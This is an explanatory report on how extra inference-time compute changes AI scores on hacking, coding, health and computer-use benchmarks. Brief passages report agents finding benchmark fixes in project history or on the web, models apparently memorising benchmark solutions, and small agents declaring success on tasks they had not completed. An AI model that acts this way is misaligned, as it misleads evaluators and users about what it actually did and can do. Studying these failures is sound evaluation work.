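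The hacking results fit this account. Agents solved about 8% of the capture-the-flag tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving at 50 million. The Last Ones would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. However, the variation around the trend is large, and AISI has not tested the trend outside hacking and software.

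### One long attempt or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues then compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, they compared a single attempt of 5 million tokens with ten of 500,000 each. The last column below gives the total budget above which ten attempts did better than one.

| Benchmark | Solved in one long attempt | Solved in at least one of ten short attempts | Difference in points | Ten attempts better from |
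|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23 to 30 million tokens |

HealthBench scores improved least when a model made one longer attempt and most when it made several attempts. A health question takes few tokens to answer, so a tenth of the budget is enough for one attempt, and another attempt may mention something the first one missed. A coding agent needs more tokens because it has to read the project, find the fault and run the tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a single agent with 10 million tokens did better than ten agents with a million each.

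Pass@10 counts a question as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so these figures assume that a system always picks a successful attempt when there is one. This assumption matters most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, which have the largest gains, because their answers are harder to check than code. Even coding systems get only part of the possible gain when they have to choose among attempts, and that share may well be smaller for expert or medical questions.

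Part of the 28-point gain on HealthBench may be grading noise. HealthBench gives partial credit, so to calculate pass@10 the researchers counted any score above 0.38 as a success. This threshold was the median of the best scores in all attempts, which is why a single attempt succeeds almost exactly half the time. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, was inconsistent, and on replies that two stronger models scored alike, its scores differed from theirs with a standard deviation of 0.24. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because they are about as often too low as too high. That is true of an average score, but pass@10 needs only one success in ten attempts, so a single score that is too high can turn a failed task into a solved one.

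On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted just one of 2,186 wrong answers, so grading errors can't explain the gain there.

Newer models tended to gain less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 even scored lower with ten short attempts than with one long one. They seem to make better use of a long attempt, so their scores drop more when it is cut short.

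### Repeated answers and feedback

Letting a model submit more than one answer within an attempt helped on every benchmark. Between the first submission and the last, the share of tasks solved rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, added only 0.3 points. Models made 90% of the 14.4-point gain on that benchmark within three or four submissions, and almost all of it before using 16 million tokens.

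Knowing whether an answer was right made a clear difference on two benchmarks. It had the large effect on Humanity's Last Exam described above, and it raised the gain from repeated answers on SWE-Bench Pro from 12.7 to 16.0 points. The differences on the other three benchmarks were too small to distinguish from chance.

This pattern makes sense if feedback matters most to a model that has no other way to check its work. On Terminal-Bench, an agent can run its program and read the output, so the grader's verdict adds less new information. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools. They kept finding new correct answers for 12 or 13 submissions, mostly through many short guesses. The gain from this guessing would be hard to get in practice, because someone who can reject a dozen wrong answers to an expert question usually knows the right one.

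### Which problems benefit from longer reasoning

Before agents became common, studies compared models that reason at length with models that don't, instead of raising a token budget. They found large differences between subjects.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) covers the simplest case, chain-of-thought prompting of ordinary models. It collects 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting improved scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern.

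On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many school and professional subjects, Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. They conclude that written reasoning mainly helps a model carry out calculations and keep track of the results. In most of their tests, a model did even better when it wrote a program and let a computer run it. The models had no special training to reason at length, so the results are a baseline for comparison rather than a guide to current models.

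*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four conventional models with five reasoning models on eight sets of problems. Two of the sets show how much it may matter that a solution is easy to check. In 3SAT, the model has to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that every clause is satisfied, and checking a solution only takes a pass through the clauses. In the traveling salesman problem, the model has to find the shortest route that visits each city once and returns to the start, and confirming that a route is the shortest is as hard as finding it.

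| Model | Type | 3SAT | Traveling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conventional | 12.9% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 81.3% | 46.7% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 88.9% | 45.8% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 96.1% | 56.4% |

The conventional model scored about the same on both problems, but the reasoning models did far better on the one whose solutions are easy to check. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that this ease of checking explains the difference. Difficulty may also contribute, because the two sets aren't equally hard and all the models struggled once a route had ten or more cities. Reasoning models are also trained differently from conventional ones, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation at inference.

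To better isolate the effect of a larger budget, researchers gave one conventional model, GPT-4o, many more tries at the same route problems. Its success rate rose from 42% to 95% on the easier problems but hardly improved on the hardest ones. The researchers knew the shortest routes in advance and counted a problem as solved if any try was correct, so a failure to recognize correct answers can't explain the lack of progress on the hardest problems.

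Scores on GPQA Diamond differed by subject, much as they did on MMLU. All the reasoning models scored at least 25 points higher on physics than on chemistry and biology, although they wrote more tokens on the chemistry questions. Balachandran and colleagues think that the physics questions depend more on chains of simple calculations, and the chemistry and biology questions more on knowledge. The set has only 19 biology questions, so the result for biology alone is weak evidence.

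The benefit extends beyond mathematics and code to scheduling. In the scheduling problems, the model had to find a meeting time that suited several people, taking account of time zones, priorities and breaks between meetings. Three of the reasoning models solved at least 80% of these problems, while conventional models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved fewer than half. An agent that schedules meetings through a calendar program would need to do the same reasoning as well as operate the program.

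### When more reasoning doesn't help

Longer reasoning can also lower a score. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One question asks how many fruits the model has if it has an apple and an orange, but includes as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned for longer. With irrelevant Python code in place of the probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80%. In their written reasoning, models sometimes considered the simple answer and then returned to the distracting details.

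DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop, from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements. The researchers got this figure by sampling five responses to each question and comparing the shorter ones with the longer ones. A model may write more when it is already getting a question wrong, so the error could be causing the extra length. When the researchers directly asked R1 for more or less reasoning, the drop did not appear. Opus 4 got worse in both tests, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

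Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so this effect probably has little influence on the usual mathematics scores.

A broader comparison found that more reasoning often did not improve agents' accuracy. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents on nine benchmarks for coding, web navigation, science and customer service. For four models, they compared a high reasoning setting with a low one or with no reasoning. Accuracy was the same or lower with the high setting in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. The high setting was also modest, at 4,096 tokens for the Anthropic models, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens for every call to the model.

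Newer models gained more consistently. In *OccuBench* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks in simulated environments, GPT-5.2 scored 54.7% without reasoning and 82.2% at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 70.2% at its low setting to 73.8% at its highest. Claude Fable 5.1 made a similarly small improvement on the financial spreadsheets in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), scoring 86.9 at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at maximum. GPT-5.2 may have gained much more because it started with no reasoning, while the two Claude models started with some.

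A small average gain can also hide larger changes in both directions. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents at a higher effort setting often solved more tasks in total but failed some that they had solved at a lower one. In one comparison, the higher setting had a net gain of 16 tasks. Some of the losses are probably due to chance, because an agent that solves a task once may fail it on a second run at the same setting.

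Extra computation also does little for an agent that has settled on a poor plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that were asked to train another model to do well on a benchmark. On GSM8K, they made about 90% of their progress in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. That slowdown alone doesn't show that they had reached a ceiling, because if a score rises steadily with the logarithm of tokens over a hundredfold increase, the second half of the budget contributes only 15% of the gain. On harder benchmarks, however, the agents spent their extra tokens refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one, and their scores stopped improving.

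### One scaffold and no computer use

McFadyen and colleagues ran all the models in their main experiment in the same simple scaffold. This made the models easy to compare, but comparing benchmarks is harder because the tools differed. Models had a terminal and Python for Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, but no tools for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. A model that could search the medical literature might make much better use of ten million tokens on HealthBench, so the flat curve there may be due as much to the lack of tools as to the medical subject matter.

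Results with one scaffold may not carry over to another. On the web-navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another. One combination of model and scaffold cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

None of the seven benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used tests computer use. The web tasks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* are closer to computer use, and one of its scaffolds works from screenshots, but it compares only two reasoning settings, which isn't enough for a scaling curve. Neither study therefore shows whether coding gains more than computer use from the same increase in budget. Results also vary within coding, which is a reason not to treat it as a single type of task. Near the top of the tested budgets, scores were rising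 by about nine points per tenfold increase in budget on Terminal-Bench and by about one point on SWE-Bench Pro.

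## How much does extra computation help with coding?

Coding is the standard example of a task that benefits from inference-time compute because an agent can test its work as it goes. Anthropic reports that an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from late 2024 solved a SWE-bench Verified issue in 12 steps, using a script that reproduced the bug to check its fix. Some other runs took more than 100 steps.

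However, the agent can't run the hidden tests that decide its score. The project usually contains regression tests, which the agent can run to check that existing functions still work, but it has to write its own test from the issue description to check that it has fixed the issue. If it has misunderstood the description, its test will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and rerunning the test won't reveal the problem.

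### One attempt or several by the same model

Anthropic reported two SWE-bench Verified scores for several of its 2025 models. One was for a single attempt, and the other was for an attempt chosen as the best of several without using the hidden tests.

| Model | Release | One attempt | Several attempts | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 | 18% |
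| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 | 21% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single-attempt score is reported as either 62.3% or 63.7%, but the two figures probably describe the same result. The lower figure appears, for example, in a table in *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), and the higher one in Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic scored the model on 489 of the 500 tasks. About 311 solved issues would be 63.7% of 489 and 62.3% of 500.

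To choose among the attempts, Anthropic discarded every patch that broke the visible regression tests and used a scoring model to pick the best of the rest, according to *Introducing Claude 4* (2025). It used the same procedure for Sonnet 4.5. Unlike pass@k, this procedure needs no hidden tests, so a developer with a good scoring model could get a similar gain on real work. Anthropic's announcements don't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate from them how many points a tenfold increase in compute would add.

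With several attempts, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 scored three points higher on this benchmark than Sonnet 4.5, released four months later, did with a single attempt.

The single attempts also used a lot of compute. Anthropic describes the 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5 as an average over ten trials with "no test-time compute", but the model had a thinking budget of 200,000 tokens. Anthropic also prompted it to write its own tests first and to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times. Anthropic seems to use the label to mean only that it didn't choose among parallel attempts. The 4.8-point gain therefore came from adding parallel scaling to an agent that already had plenty of serial compute.

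Sonnet 4.5 scores 70.0% in a single attempt on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which runs every model in the same minimal scaffold with a command line as its only tool. That is 7.2 points below Anthropic's single-attempt score, a larger difference than the gain from parallel attempts. The prompts and tools differ, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the extra steps that Anthropic encouraged.

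### Experiments with software agents

Ma and colleagues tested longer reasoning and parallel attempts separately, using Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, an open model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card when compressed. They collected 9,000 issues from 300 software projects and had DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, try to solve them. They trained the small model on the reasoning from R1's successful attempts. For comparison, they trained another copy on short reasoning written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

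Of two copies of the same model, the one with short reasoning solved 28.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the one with long reasoning solved 37.6%. They found the file that needed changing at similar rates (69% and 72%), so most of the improvement probably came from working out the right change after finding the file. The two copies were trained using different teacher models, which may account for some of the difference.

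With eight attempts per issue, the score rose from 37.6% to 46.0%, slightly above the 45.6% of OpenAI's o1. The researchers scored and pruned the attempts after the model chose the relevant files and again after it located the fault. They then ran the remaining patches against regression tests and a script that reproduced the bug, and a trained ranking model chose the final patch. In a test on 100 issues, picking at random instead among patches that passed the model's own checks gave a lower score with eight attempts than with fewer, perhaps because some wrong patches also passed.

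The two kinds of scaling also differed on hard problems, where longer reasoning helped and extra attempts did not. Ma and colleagues grouped the issues by how many of the 30 best systems on the public leaderboard had solved them. The hardest group they studied contained issues that five to ten of those systems had solved. In that group, the copy with long reasoning solved about six times as many issues as the copy with short reasoning. Extra attempts raised the score in every other group but lowered it slightly in this one. This fits the expectation that resampling does little when a model almost never finds the right approach, although a sample of 100 issues contains few of the hardest ones.

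One reason may be that separate attempts tend to repeat the same mistake. In *SWE-Replay*, Ding and Zhang (2026) describe an issue whose text named the file `message.py`. The agent kept editing that file in fresh attempts, but the fault was in `utils.py`. To get more variety, they give each attempt after the first an even chance of starting afresh or of returning to a step in an earlier attempt and taking a different action there. The method favors steps where the agent had looked at an unusual set of files and reasoned at length. It ignores attempts whose patches broke the regression tests.

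Ding and Zhang compared this method with ten fresh attempts per issue. For both methods, they discarded patches that failed regression tests and took a majority vote among the rest. Their main results don't include a single-attempt baseline, but Vals AI ran the same two Gemini models once per issue in the same scaffold, which allows a rough comparison of scores and costs per issue.

| Model | One attempt (Vals AI) | Ten fresh attempts | Ten attempts with branching |
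|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4%, $0.35 | 58.0%, $1.52 | 60.2%, $1.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4%, $0.77 | 75.4%, $2.88 | 75.6%, $2.38 |

Ten attempts seem to have raised the weaker model's score by a few points without improving the stronger model's. The first column comes from a different evaluator, so a difference of a point or two means little. Anthropic's gains were larger, at five to seven points. The method of choosing among attempts probably explains some of the difference, because a scoring model can pick a correct patch that is too rare to win a vote. Ding and Zhang also ran Gemini 3 Pro at a low temperature, which makes a model's outputs more alike.

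Branching itself mainly saved money, cutting costs by 11% to 17% on SWE-bench Verified. The "3.8%" improvement in the abstract is relative and amounts to 2.2 points. The gain for Gemini 3 Pro was only 0.2 points, which is well within the noise. *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, from Verdent, a company with its own coding agent, found that one model's score differed by up to 1.2 points between cloud providers. The largest gain came on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages, where a small open model, Devstral Small 2, rose from 31.0% to 38.0%. The same model barely improved on SWE-Bench Pro.

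In early 2025, price was a serious objection to making extra attempts. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab spent about $2,300 to run its CodeMonkeys system on all of SWE-bench Verified, or $4.60 per issue. CodeMonkeys has the model write tests as well as patches, keeps the three patches that pass the most tests, and then writes more tests to distinguish between them. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports that the company tried majority voting for its own agent but didn't pursue it because it cost too much for everyday use. Prices have since fallen far enough to weaken this objection. In the Vals AI results, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% of the issues in one attempt at ten cents each, so ten attempts at an issue would cost about a dollar.

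### Many short attempts or fewer long ones

A fixed budget can be spent on many short attempts or fewer long ones. At the end of 2024, the two approaches gave almost the same result on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. Binksmith and colleagues list a score of 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the best of 128 half-hour attempts, and 0.60 for o1-preview, from the best of 16 two-hour attempts. The Claude attempts took 64 hours of running time and cost an estimated $1,300, while the o1-preview attempts took 32 hours and cost about $600.

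The two systems used different models and scaffolds, so this doesn't show that longer attempts are twice as efficient. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.39 with the same 128 half-hour attempts, so a single model update made a much larger difference than the choice between the two schedules.

The median human expert scored 0.05 with two hours to work on a single attempt and 0.66 with eight. People need time to understand a problem before they make progress, whereas AI agents in 2024 could make some progress in half an hour and then start a new attempt.

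Taking the best of 128 attempts is more realistic on RE-Bench than on SWE-bench. Someone who wants a faster program can time all 128 versions and keep the fastest, but there is no such measurement for choosing among 128 attempts to fix a bug.

These results are now out of date. By May 2025, METR had found that o4-mini, with 32 hours in total, scored above the median human expert on average across five of the seven tasks. More recent results from McFadyen and colleagues suggest that one long attempt works best on SWE-Bench Pro unless the budget is very large.

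### Effort settings on newer models

Developers now offer serial scaling as a setting. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the model receives the chosen effort level with the user's request. Anthropic trains the model to adjust its thoroughness to that level, so at a higher level it plans more, checks more and works longer before treating a task as done. In Anthropic's example, the high setting uses about seven times as many tokens as the lower one on the same prompt.

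Published results by effort level show more about progress between models than about the value of effort. AI Productivity's *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks* reports, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that Claude Opus 4.8 at its lowest setting beat earlier Claude models at their highest on SWE-Bench Pro. According to claudefa.st, Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort also outscored Fable 5 at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, for about a quarter of the cost.

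The highest effort setting isn't always the best. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* notes that on two benchmarks, Opus 5 did slightly worse at maximum effort than at xhigh, the next level down, while costing more. Anthropic recommends starting with xhigh for coding.

The most recent scores come from the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers two newer coding benchmarks and Terminal-Bench-Science.

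| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% (xhigh effort) | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% | 58.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% (medium effort) | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% (xhigh effort) | 56.3% | 52.6% |

Fable 5.2 scored 16.7 points higher than Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode at the same effort level. Models learn in training how many tokens to use at each level, so the two may have used different amounts of compute, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The Gemini score is for medium effort, so it is a poor basis for ranking Gemini against a model at xhigh.

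The Vals AI results are a better check because they include token counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.0% of SWE-bench Verified using 1.36 million tokens per issue, while Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% using 1.09 million. On the 42 issues that would take an engineer one to four hours, Sonnet 4.5 solved 31% and Opus 5 solved 90%. Across the leaderboard, models that used more tokens did not consistently score higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 5.92 million tokens per issue and scored 80.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol used about half a million and scored 96.2%. Extra tokens may still help an individual model, but they explain little of the difference between models.

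Results on command-line tasks are similar. The reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 82% at maximum effort, with a budget of one million tokens per task and the standard time limits. The six somewhat older models that McFadyen and colleagues tested averaged about 66% with a budget of ten million. A successor, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is much harder. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3%, which leaves plenty of room for larger budgets to raise scores.

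### Flawed tasks and scores near the ceiling

SWE-bench Verified no longer has much room to show further gains, and its flaws were hiding gains well before scores approached 100%. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), equal to 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

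In one of the faulty tasks, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. Another issue describes one fault in a SymPy function, but its tests also check the fixes for two other faults. An agent can't learn what such tests require by reasoning for longer.

If models could solve none of these 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, below the 88% that the median forecaster predicted for the end of 2025. In Anthropic's results, Sonnet 4 would then have had 10.9 points left to gain, and several attempts raised its score by 7.5 points, or 69% of that. Sonnet 4.5 would have had 6.4 points left, and its score rose by 4.8, or 75%. The newer model's smaller gain would therefore come from a shortage of solvable tasks, not from extra attempts becoming less useful.

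Opus 5 exceeded this ceiling, though. It failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses, but memorization more likely explains many of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter required by the tests but not by the issue, along with the version of the Django web framework that introduced it. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Because Opus 5 already scores 97%, extra compute could add at most three points.

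Passing the hidden tests doesn't guarantee a good patch. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed patches that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) The review covered only 95 of the 500 issues, so it may not represent the whole benchmark, but it suggests that a higher score from extra attempts could overstate the gain in usable code.

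SWE-Bench Pro has the same problems. Some of its tests are too strict, and others are so loose that an incomplete fix can pass. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An agent with many steps can also look up the answer. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, a coding tool company, audited Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and found that in 63% of its successful attempts, the agent had found the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Those attempts had contributed about 55 points to the original score, and the model lost only 14, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix. Even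 so, a scaling curve measured without such a block could rise partly because a longer search is more likely to turn up the answer.

The broken tasks may also explain why McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain on SWE-Bench Pro from nearly doubling the budget. Their models already solved more than two thirds of the tasks. If about 30% are broken, few tasks were left that an agent could solve by ordinary means, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence about whether extra computation helps with coding.

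## How much does extra computation help with computer use?

Extra computation also raises computer-use scores, in some experiments by about as much as it raises coding scores. The gain depends on how the agent uses the compute. Longer reasoning and higher step limits have often added only a few points, while choosing the best of ten attempts has added seven to ten points. New training and direct access to files and commands have sometimes raised scores much more.

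### Low scores and inaccurate clicks

In 2025 there were two reasons to expect small gains from extra computation. Agents were much worse at computer use than at coding, and reasoning can't fix many of the mistakes they made.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimates time horizons on nine benchmarks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. On OSWorld and WebArena, the best horizons were about 50 times shorter.

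METR's model assumes that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. Under that assumption, a horizon 50 times shorter makes the odds about 30 times lower on tasks that take people equally long. If the best agent on coding tasks completes 90% of those of a certain length, the best agent on computer-use tasks would complete about 23% of those of the same length. This estimate is rough because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and borrowed the factor of 1.8 from its own software tasks. METR also puts the gap in horizons at 40 to 100 times elsewhere in the same post.

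This comparison shows how skilled the agents were but not how they respond to extra compute, because METR used published scores and didn't vary any budgets. An agent that starts far behind can still gain as many points from a tenfold increase in compute as one that starts ahead. Computer-use horizons were roughly two years behind the others but doubling about as fast, although that growth came from better training, better scaffolds and larger budgets together.

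The second reason is that agents misplace their clicks. According to METR, OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of failed examples. If those clicks caused the failures, perfect planning would have prevented at most a quarter of all failures. METR doubts that clicking explains the whole gap, because scores were also low on WebArena, where an agent can read the page as text.

Clicking soon became less of an obstacle. *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which one model plans each action and another finds the place to click. A larger clicking model raised accuracy on a difficult pointing test from 50.1% to 63.6%, but raised the agent's score on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of OSWorld, only from 53.1% to 55.4%. Replacing the planner, o3, with GPT-5 while keeping the smaller clicking model raised the score from 53.1% to 61.0%. By then, planning was probably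 limiting the agent more than clicking was, so there was more that reasoning could improve.

### Longer reasoning and more steps

Reasoning before a click improved accuracy little or not at all. When Yang and colleagues trained their smaller clicking model to write out its reasoning before giving coordinates, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 46.9% on the difficult pointing test and rose by less than a percentage point on an easier one.

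Reasoning about what to do next is more useful, but most of the benefit may come from the first few sentences. In the WebArena experiments by Shen and colleagues, the agent chose page elements by number, so it didn't have to aim the mouse. It solved 14.8% of the tasks when it only named its next action and 23.8% when it first wrote brief reasoning. Further reasoning added little. When the researchers told the agent to think again before acting, it changed its action only 15% of the time, mostly to reorder the same subtasks. Asking it to reconsider a task it had declared finished helped more, and it changed course about 25% of the time.

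A higher step limit helps only if the agent would otherwise run out of steps. According to Epoch AI, most OSWorld tasks take fewer than ten clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, and only 5% take more than 50. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps should therefore make little difference, and Yang and colleagues found a gain of about two points.

Three other works allow similar comparisons. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, tested Agent S3 on Windows tasks. *MolmoWeb* (2026) includes results for Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of tasks on live websites. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the lab behind the original OSWorld, presents a set of much longer tasks.

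| Agent | Benchmark | Step limit | Score | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with a separate clicking model | OSWorld | 50 to 100 | 41.3% to 43.4% | Yang and colleagues |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | WindowsAgentArena | 50 to 100 | 49.0% to 50.2% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | WebVoyager | 30 to 100 | 74.4% to 85.6% | *MolmoWeb* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Online-Mind2Web | 30 to 100 | 34.8% to 44.8% | *MolmoWeb* |
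| Gemini 3 Flash | DeepShop | 30 to 100 | 45.1% to 55.3% | *MolmoWeb* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | WebTailBench | 30 to 100 | 62.1% to 63.5% | *MolmoWeb* |
| GPT-5.5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 150 to 500 | About 14% at both limits | *OSWorld 2.0* |

The web agent gained ten points or more on three of its four benchmarks, probably because it started from a low limit and had to open and scroll through many pages. It read each page as text, so these results show the benefit of exploring more rather than clicking more accurately. GPT-5.5 gained nothing on OSWorld 2.0, although the tasks are long. It used an average of only 95 of the 500 steps it was allowed, so the limit rarely stopped it.

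Small models can also stop too soon. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, tested four small open models on OSWorld with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. Most of the models' scores barely changed. In the model whose failures they examined, fewer runs ended for lack of steps when the limit was higher, but more ended with the agent declaring success on a task it hadn't completed.

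Lee and Choi got a larger gain by giving the models screenshots from earlier steps. With none, the models averaged about 18% and often clicked the same menu items repeatedly. One earlier screenshot raised the average to over 25%, and four raised it to 28.6%. With eight, the average fell to 27.2%, although the models had more input to process at every step.

### Several proposals for each action

An agent can also use parallel compute at each step. In GTA1, the planner proposes several actions and a judge model picks one. This works even when actions can't be undone, because the agent carries out only the chosen one.

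With o3 as planner and judge, using eight proposals per step instead of one raised the OSWorld score from 41.3% to 43.4% at a limit of 50 steps and from 43.4% to 45.2% at a limit of 100. Each gain is about seven tasks out of 369. Generating eight proposals takes roughly eight times as much planning, so the score rises by only about two points per tenfold increase in proposals.

The method helped a weaker agent more. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, scored higher with 32 proposals per step and a limit of 15 steps than with one proposal per step and a limit of 100 steps.

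Lee and Choi had less success when they used small open models as planners. Splitting the work between a planner and a clicking model lowered the score compared with using one model for both. Generating four plans per step instead of one recovered part of the loss but used many more tokens. Some of that recovery came from avoiding plans in the wrong format, which the clicking model couldn't use.

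### Choosing among whole attempts

The largest measured gains on OSWorld come from repeating the whole task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with a method they call Behavior Judge. They ran Agent S3 up to ten times on each task from the same starting state. For every action, a model compared the screenshots from before and after, including a close-up of the area around the pointer, and described what had changed. A judge model then compared these descriptions across attempts and picked one attempt.

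| Model | One attempt | Judge's choice from four | Judge's choice from ten | At least one of four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 68.2% |

Ten attempts raised GPT-5's score by 7.3 points and GPT-5 Mini's by 10.4, removing about a fifth of each model's failures. For Anthropic's models on SWE-bench Verified, choosing among several attempts removed 18% to 27% of failures. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts, but it doesn't clearly show that coding gains more than computer use from parallel attempts.

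That is surprising, because a coding agent can run tests on each patch, while most computer-use tasks have no tests. The before-and-after screenshots may partly make up for this, since they show whether a click on "Save" saved the file, which the agent may have misjudged.

The quality of the judge matters at least as much as the number of attempts. When a different judge scored each of GPT-5 Mini's ten attempts separately instead of comparing them, its choices solved 50.4% of the tasks, hardly better than a single attempt. When Behavior Judge compared screenshots without the written accounts, its choices solved 56.0%. With four attempts, even using the accounts, it achieved only 32% of the possible gain for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-5 Mini. Coding systems achieved between about a quarter and three quarters of the possible gain.

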